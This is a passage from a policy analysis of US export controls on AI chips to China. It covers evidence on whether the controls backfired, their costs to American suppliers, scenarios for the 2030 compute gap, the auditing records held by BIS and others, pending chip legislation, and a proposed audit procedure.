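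Allen replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the controls. The government called for it in 2006, and its 2015 roadmap, part of the Made in China 2025 programme, set targets for replacing imported equipment three years before the first of the modern controls. Research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers grew extremely fast both before and after the controls began, though its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. In Allen's view, no change in American policy would persuade Beijing to give up this goal. He argues by analogy that if the United States offered China unlimited nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and go on building its own.

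An example that Brookings uses against the controls supports Allen's argument more than the critics'. In the early 2000s, Chinese authorities refused to license Visa and Mastercard for domestic payments until UnionPay, a Chinese network, had time to develop. The United States had no export controls on payment cards. Beijing protected UnionPay because it wanted a national champion, and it might well have eventually restricted Nvidia for the same reason, even without controls on chips.

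China's drive to replace foreign suppliers predates the controls, but they may still have strengthened it. Allen accepts that the controls made both the government and Chinese companies more eager to find substitutes, especially after April 2018, when Washington cut off the telecommunications firm ZTE. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people, including its suppliers' staff, working to replace American technology because it feared future controls, though no significant American control yet applied to it. But the controls also limited China's ability to make substitutes, since the 2022 rules cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise.

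Lithography offers a rough test of whether the controls sped up China's own development. China's 2015 roadmap, set before the controls, called for Chinese-made immersion machines before 2025, but reports of production came only in July 2026. The timetable may always have been too optimistic, but if the controls had sped up the work, the machines should have arrived closer to the deadline.

#### What happened to the Chinese firms

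The best statistical evidence for the backfire argument comes from an older rule. In 2006, BIS proposed restricting 77 categories of goods that the Chinese military might use. After public comments, it dropped 18 and controlled the other 59 from June 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

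Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from the whole world by 55.4%, so other countries did not make up the loss. The affected firms increased their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies. Private companies accounted for most of the importers' response, which makes it less likely that the government simply ordered it.

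The officials chose the 18 categories after considering military usefulness, the extent of American exports and whether other countries sold the goods. Controlled goods may therefore have been harder to replace, which would have given their importers a stronger reason to do research. An increase in patents also doesn't show that the firms could make goods as good as those they had lost. The 2007 rule still let Chinese firms import most of the equipment they needed to develop a substitute. The recent chip controls restrict both chips and the machines for making them, so a similar burst of research may produce much less.

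Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) find more damage from the Entity List. In *Technological Decoupling?*, they matched listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced both the number and the quality of the listed firms' patents. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors, which suggests that the list does harm by ending collaboration. That may explain part of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues, since importers in 2007 lost components, whereas a listed company can also lose its research partners. It can't explain all of the disagreement, because several other studies find that firms innovate more after they are listed.

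Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, looked at size instead of patents. Listing cut a Chinese firm's revenue by 58%, its employment by 33% and its assets by 36%, but did not significantly affect its solvency. However, the researchers could not systematically track new companies that listed firms set up to get around the rules. If a firm moves half of its business to a sister company, its recorded revenue halves even though China has lost nothing.

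### What the controls cost American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had placed on one of its lists. It compares each company, over the three years before and after the listing, with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

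| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Change |
|---|---|
| Share price, relative to the market, within 20 days | −2.5% |
| Market value of the average supplier | −$857 million |
| Market value of all 156 suppliers together | −$130 billion |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | −25% of its average |
| Employment | −6.6% |
| Capital investment | No significant change |

The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. The suppliers did not find new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the ones they lost within three years. The listed Chinese firms coped better, replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones and buying more from their existing suppliers in other countries.

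The comparison is careful, but one choice may exaggerate the losses in revenue and jobs. When BIS listed a customer several times under different names, Crosignani and colleagues counted the supplier only if the first listing had also hurt its share price the most. This removed 17 of the 156 cases, and they report similar but noisier results when they include those cases. A larger limitation for the chip debate is that the share-price events run from 2010 to 2022 and involve many industries, so they provide little evidence about the countrywide chip rules of October 2022.

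Andreas Schumacher studied the 2022 rules directly in CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, using 30 leading chip companies. The affected companies spent 68% more on research in the two years after the rules than in the two years before, while unaffected companies spent 27% more. Taken literally, the difference means the controls added 41 percentage points to growth in research spending.

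Schumacher doesn't credit the export controls with the growth in research spending at the affected companies, and readers shouldn't either. These companies sold AI hardware, and an AI boom followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT less than two months after the rules came out. If their research spending would have grown by 80% without the controls, instead of the actual 68%, the controls reduced its growth by 12 percentage points. The 2019 restrictions on Huawei provide a somewhat better test because no such boom followed. Research spending then rose by about 30% at both affected and unaffected companies, which suggests that the restrictions did little harm.

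Chip equipment makers' sales to China grew for years after the controls began. Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue from China grew faster than their revenue elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024. He attributes this mainly to customers stockpiling machines before the next round of restrictions, which would mean part of the cost has only been postponed.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, examined monthly trade up to August 2024. American chip exports to China fell by 21% because of the controls. Exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year, and the increase appeared about eight months after a new measure. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that China adjusted its purchases in case restrictions tightened.

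Two of Allen's findings complicate that result. First, stockpiling would produce the same increase, even if Chinese factories had not yet installed the machines. Second, American toolmakers have moved production abroad. Their sales to China were 1.6 times recorded US equipment exports in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Some of the equipment counted as Singapore's exports comes from American companies' factories there, so it isn't a loss to American firms.

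The largest figure for lost sales is a projection for a hypothetical case. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), another ITIF publication, estimated that American firms would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year if they stopped selling chips to China entirely. In the model, firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan gain $62 billion and mainland Chinese firms gain $9 billion. Most of the lost business would go to allies, so the effect on the lead depends on whether the lead is defined to include them.

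American firms' lost revenue matters for the lead only in relation to what Chinese competitors lose. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* makes this argument in reply to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study. It accepts that the controls reduce American profits but argues that foreign competitors who undercut them are the greater danger. On the available estimates, a listing costs the Chinese target 58% of its revenue and its American suppliers 8.6% of theirs. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, but the target usually seems to lose much more. A smaller annual loss to American research could still matter over a decade, and no study has followed the recent chip rules that long.

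### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group estimates what two policies would do from now on, not what would have happened since 2018 without the controls. In its transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the big American cloud providers. In its strict scenario, Washington cracks down on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales, as mentioned earlier. For 2030, each scenario has a version in which China fails to expand chip production much and one in which it succeeds.

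| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

The transactional scenario also assumes that the US government shuts down smuggling and unregulated rentals. This may be why its 2027 gap is slightly larger than the sixfold gap at which the strict scenario starts.

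If Chinese production stays weak, strict enforcement makes the gap in 2030 more than three times as large as the transactional policy does. If production is strong, the gap is only about 1.7 times as large. Both comparisons assume that American policy doesn't affect China's success, which is roughly Allen's position. The critics believe that strict controls would make China succeed. If they are right, the comparison should be between strict enforcement with strong production and a transactional policy with weak production. The gap is fivefold in both cases, so strict enforcement would not widen the lead.

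Each of these projections describes the gap that should follow if the government adopts a particular policy, enforces it successfully and China's factories perform as assumed. Nobody can check them against records, as they could a count of chips delivered last year, and a better count would not remove the uncertainty about Chinese yields or American politics in 2029. The starting point is also uncertain, because the estimates of China's present compute are consistent with an American advantage of three to eight times.

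A gap of five in 2030 would not identify the cause either, because the projections for both policies include it. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled course between the two policies, in which case neither projection could ever be tested.

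## Who can audit the claim, and with what records?

Records that could answer most of the open questions already exist, but they are spread across different agencies and companies, nearly all of which have a stake in the answer.

| Holder | Records | What outsiders can see | Likely slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Licences, end-use checks, investigations | Rules, blacklists, penalties | Understates leaks, except when asking for money |
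| Intelligence agencies | Intercepts, informants, satellite images | Leaks and old declassified papers | Overstates threats |
| Customs services | A declaration for each shipment | Monthly totals by product and country | Trading hubs understate diversion |
| Nvidia and server makers | Serial numbers, orders, site visits | Revenue by region, public statements | Understates diversion, overstates the cost of controls |
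| Cloud providers | Contracts and customers | Leases that they announce or that leak | Understates Chinese customers |
| Chinese firms and ministries | Purchases, import approvals, factory output | Tenders, company filings, speeches | Overstates Chinese chips, understates reliance on restricted ones |

BIS has the broadest legal reach, since it can demand books and records from anyone subject to the controls, but it publishes little of what it collects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), BIS has not published its annual report on trade with China since 2022. Official figures have also changed along with policy. In June 2025, when the Commerce Department was defending its controls, Jeffrey Kessler gave a low estimate of Huawei's output that suited its case. Officials reportedly used a far higher estimate before the H200 decision, which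 made H200 sales look less harmful.

Intelligence agencies may have the best evidence about smuggling routes, but it is also the evidence outsiders know least about. An agency suffers more for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm, so its warnings may overstate the threat. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that senior Commerce officials ignored intelligence warnings about chip sales to Megaspeed. Nobody outside the government can judge how good those warnings were, and the people who described them to reporters may have wanted to shift the blame.

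Customs totals, such as those showing the surge in Malaysia's imports from Taiwan, can raise a suspicion but are rarely enough to test it. Malaysian officials have a reason not to examine re-exports too closely because the country earns a lot from servers and data centres, though American pressure now gives them a reason to publicise seizures.

Nvidia reports revenue by region, but it reportedly changed how it calculates this breakdown around June 2025, when it barred sales to Megaspeed. Most sales to Singapore then appeared as American sales, so outside analysts lost a data series they had used to track shipments there. The change may have had an ordinary accounting reason. But the Congressional Research Service also cites trade data that reportedly show Nvidia hardware reaching entities linked to Megaspeed after the ban, so the company's statements need to be checked against shipping records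 where those exist.

Congress can obtain firmer evidence than press statements. Two committee chairmen questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath on 2 December 2026 and published the transcript five days later (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

Cloud contracts can change before analysts have counted them. Tencent reportedly signed a five-year lease for several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia in September 2026, and Oracle reportedly cancelled it in November under pressure from the Trump administration. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms in future contracts. That instruction would be pointless unless some of these customers were selling about half or more of their services to Chinese firms.

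The Chinese government approves imports of advanced chips company by company, so its records should show who may buy them and how many. Those records could resolve a large discrepancy. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for Beijing's approval. That is fifteen times the number Grunewald thinks reached the mainland, and releasing them would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's total for Chinese companies. The estimate is hard to reconcile with Kessler's remark in July that very few had shipped, or with Nvidia's statement that it had stopped shipping them. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS's licensing and shipping records should also show whether those chips exist.

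Outsiders occasionally collect evidence on their own. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reportedly identified 32 restricted Nvidia B300 chips on the networks of China Telecom, a state-owned company. A search like this can prove that some chips are present, but it finds only machines detectable from outside.

### What the law lets the public see

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps most of BIS's evidence secret. Its confidentiality rule, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, covers licence applications, licences, evidence from investigations and anything a company submits under a reporting requirement. BIS must withhold all of this from the public, even when someone files a freedom-of-information request, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

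BIS must also give the information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if the committee's chairman or senior minority member asks. The committee and its members may not disclose anything a company submitted in confidence unless "the full committee determines" that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can see the records too, but its staff may pass confidential material only to Congress.

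Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, relied on this Act when he published the H200 licence records in November 2026. The committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the Act's history. Its announcement cites the chairman's own "authorities" and doesn't mention a committee vote. The statute gives the decision to the full committee, so the announcement alone doesn't establish that Mast met this condition. He may have obtained a vote without mentioning it, or decided that the restriction didn't cover the material.

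The disclosure covered six months of applications for two companies' chips and happened only because one chairman chose to make it. Public Law 119-34 may provide a more regular source, because it requires BIS to report to Congress every year on licences and end-use checks. Outsiders can use those reports only if Congress or the Secretary releases them.

### What official reviewers found at BIS

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), its newest review of BIS, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But 104 of the 182 new positions were unrelated to export controls and went to an office that protects the American communications supply chain. The branch that handles licences grew from 217 to 218 positions, while the number of applications BIS processed each year rose by 53%, to almost 38,000 in 2023. BIS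 last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, and officials could not show that anyone had used it after 2017.

GAO also found that the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which review licence applications, couldn't easily see all of BIS's information about the buyers. BIS processes applications in one system, sends them to reviewers through another and keeps background reports on foreign buyers in a third. Reviewers sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to trigger the dispute process, in which BIS shares more information. Defense officials also said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences. BIS acknowledged doing so for five and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations.

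The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, examines end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. It covers checks made after shipment to China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. BIS approved 642 such checks for 9.3 million exports, or about one for every 14,600. Chips may be checked more often than this ratio suggests, because the 9.3 million exports include ordinary goods that need no licence. Nobody has published the ratio for AI chips alone.

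Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in BIS's system. Officials had never carried out 23 of those, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of this only from the audit. The goods in the 23 missed checks were worth $1.75 million, enough to buy about 70 H100s, so the direct loss was tiny and the finding matters more as evidence about record-keeping. BIS accepted both recommendations and blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses. It disputed the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement.

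The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026), which covers exports to Russia and Belarus, concluded that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has "no real ability to measure" how much its checks on shipments improve compliance. Specialists chose which shipments to check by searching millions of records by hand. One looked back twelve months and another up to five years. In a review of 157 checks, 111 lacked supporting records in the official system, and BIS could find no documents at all for seven.

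In that report, officials rated 544 of 676 checks favourable and 38 unfavourable, and could not complete the other 94. The share of checked buyers breaking the rules could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 20%. Even an exact figure would not apply to exports in general, because BIS picks the shipments it finds most suspicious for checking.

A random sample would avoid the selection problem. If BIS picked 400 exported AI servers at random and couldn't account for 10% of them, the true share for all exported AI servers would probably be between 7% and 13%. BIS carried out 1,509 end-use checks of all kinds in 2023, so checking 400 servers would take roughly a quarter of a year's effort. The sample would also replace the least certain number in the smuggling estimates, the share of smuggling that investigators detect.

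Money is part of the difficulty. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget from three reported cases.

Neither GAO nor the inspector general has estimated whether the chip controls work. Senators asked GAO to study this and report by December 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Request GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*. An earlier GAO report on the chip rules, titled *Export Controls*, describes how BIS issued them and what companies did to comply.

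### The Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act

The *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (H.R. 8287), which Representatives Greg Stanton and Darrell Issa introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026, would give the State Department's intelligence bureau 360 days to report on how well the semiconductor controls on China have worked. The bureau would coordinate with BIS and the Director of National Intelligence. Putting another department in charge is sensible because BIS would otherwise be evaluating its own work.

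The report would list every control on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. For each one it would give the original purpose and an analysis, with quantitative data "to the maximum extent practicable", of the effects on:

- China's military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities
- its ability to develop, make and acquire advanced chips
- its AI capabilities, including computing capacity and use of its models
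- the revenue and market share of American companies, and whether allied or Chinese firms took any lost sales
- long-term American technology leadership

The report would then state whether the control had achieved its purpose and whether China could get comparable goods elsewhere. The department would have to post the report on its website and could add a classified annex.

The bill doesn't specify a unit of compute, a threshold for success or a method for estimating what would have happened without the controls. Its opening section also states that the controls "have impacted" China's military modernisation and AI development, which is part of what the report is supposed to assess.

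congress.wiki, a site that summarises bills, raises the objection that detailed publication could expose enforcement methods and gaps for adversaries to exploit. This is a fair concern about, say, how BIS picks suspicious shipments, and such details belong in the annex. It is much weaker as an objection to publishing national totals, because Chinese buyers already know what they bought. The site also warns that the work could take staff away from other duties, which is a real cost for a bureau as stretched as BIS.

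The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill 43 to 0 on 22 April 2026, according to FYI's legislative tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*. Amendments before the vote may have changed some of these details. The Lobby's tracker of the same name lists passage in both chambers as pending. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if it became law in December 2026, the report might not appear until December 2027.

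### Location verification under the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require sellers to secure exported AI chips with a mechanism for checking whether someone has diverted them. In the most demanding version of this mechanism, a trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the computer is in Singapore and receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the reply must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. That rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but can make it arrive sooner only if someone extracts the key and answers from a closer machine.

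The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among security mechanisms. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which counts "periodic on-site audits" as one such mechanism. Company attestations are another option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The choice matters a great deal for measurement because an attestation is only the word of an interested party.

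If chips sent signed replies, analysts could estimate smuggling without guessing how much of it investigators detect. Suppose that sellers export a million chips, and 950,000 send replies from approved places, 10,000 send them from elsewhere and 40,000 send none. Between 10,000 and 50,000 chips would then be outside approved places. The range is wide because a chip that sends no reply may be broken, in storage or deliberately offline, but inspectors would know which 50,000 chips to look for.

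The location data would cover only part of China's compute. It would miss most of the chips that smugglers have already brought in, and it would not include Huawei's chips. A chip that Alibaba rents in Malaysia would correctly appear in the data as located in Malaysia. The public might not see the results, because the confidentiality rule would cover any location data that companies had to report to BIS.

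The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. The staff's reported remark is second-hand, but more persuasive than the association's statement because it contradicts Nvidia's own trade group.

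Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects instead that the bill is too weak. Companies can move or replace machines before a predictable inspection, as prosecutors say happened with the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that AI has outgrown a policy centred on hardware. If so, location data would be less useful for holding China back, but just as useful for counting chips.

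The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. Negotiators put it into the annual defence bill with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The text came out on 8 December and was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day, before final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

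### A procedure for an audit

The procedure below is the author's synthesis, and no agency has adopted it. GAO would be a natural choice to carry it out because it can see BIS's records and is outside the department that enforces the controls.

An auditor would first state the claim so that evidence could prove it false, for example, "On 31 December 2027, American companies will use at least four times as much compute as Chinese companies, wherever the chips are." The fourfold threshold is only an illustration, and officials should set their own in advance. The auditor would also fix the unit, such as H100 equivalents at dense 8-bit speed, and decide how to count an American chip that a Chinese company rents.

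The next step is to grade each source by how easily its holder could mislead:

| Grade | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Someone without a stake can check it | A random count of servers by serial number |
| Fair | The holder faces a penalty for lying | Sworn testimony, licence applications |
| Weak | Nobody can check it, but it goes against the holder's interest | Nvidia's reported remark to Foster |
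| Poor | Nobody can check it, and it helps the holder | A company's statement that it found its missing chips |

The auditor should grade each source separately for each fact it has to support, because a licence application can be fair evidence of what a seller asked to export without showing what arrived.

The auditor would then estimate China's compute by two methods that share no inputs. ChinaTalk's sum of sources and Corvino's calculation from demand would be a good starting pair. Listing every input side by side would expose any overlap, such as the same figure for Huawei's sales. If each method has a typical error of *s*, and the errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of the two has an error of:

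**s × √((1 + r) / 2)**

Averaging two estimates cuts the error by 29% if their errors are independent (*r* = 0), but by only 5% if the correlation is 0.8, so a second estimate that shares most of its inputs with the first adds little accuracy.

The auditor should publish the whole range, and both results if they disagree. The claim passes if the whole range lies above the threshold, fails if all of it lies below, and is otherwise undecided. With the earlier range of 3.0 to 8.2 for the American advantage, a claimed twofold lead would pass, a tenfold lead would fail, and a fourfold lead would be undecided.

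Testing whether the controls cause the lead requires a separate prediction, and the November 2026 rule on remote access offers a good opportunity to make one. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that Chinese companies would rent the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. An auditor could announce now that 2.8 million or more will count against the rule and less than 1 million in its favour. The evidence would have to come from cloud providers' contracts, not from press reports.
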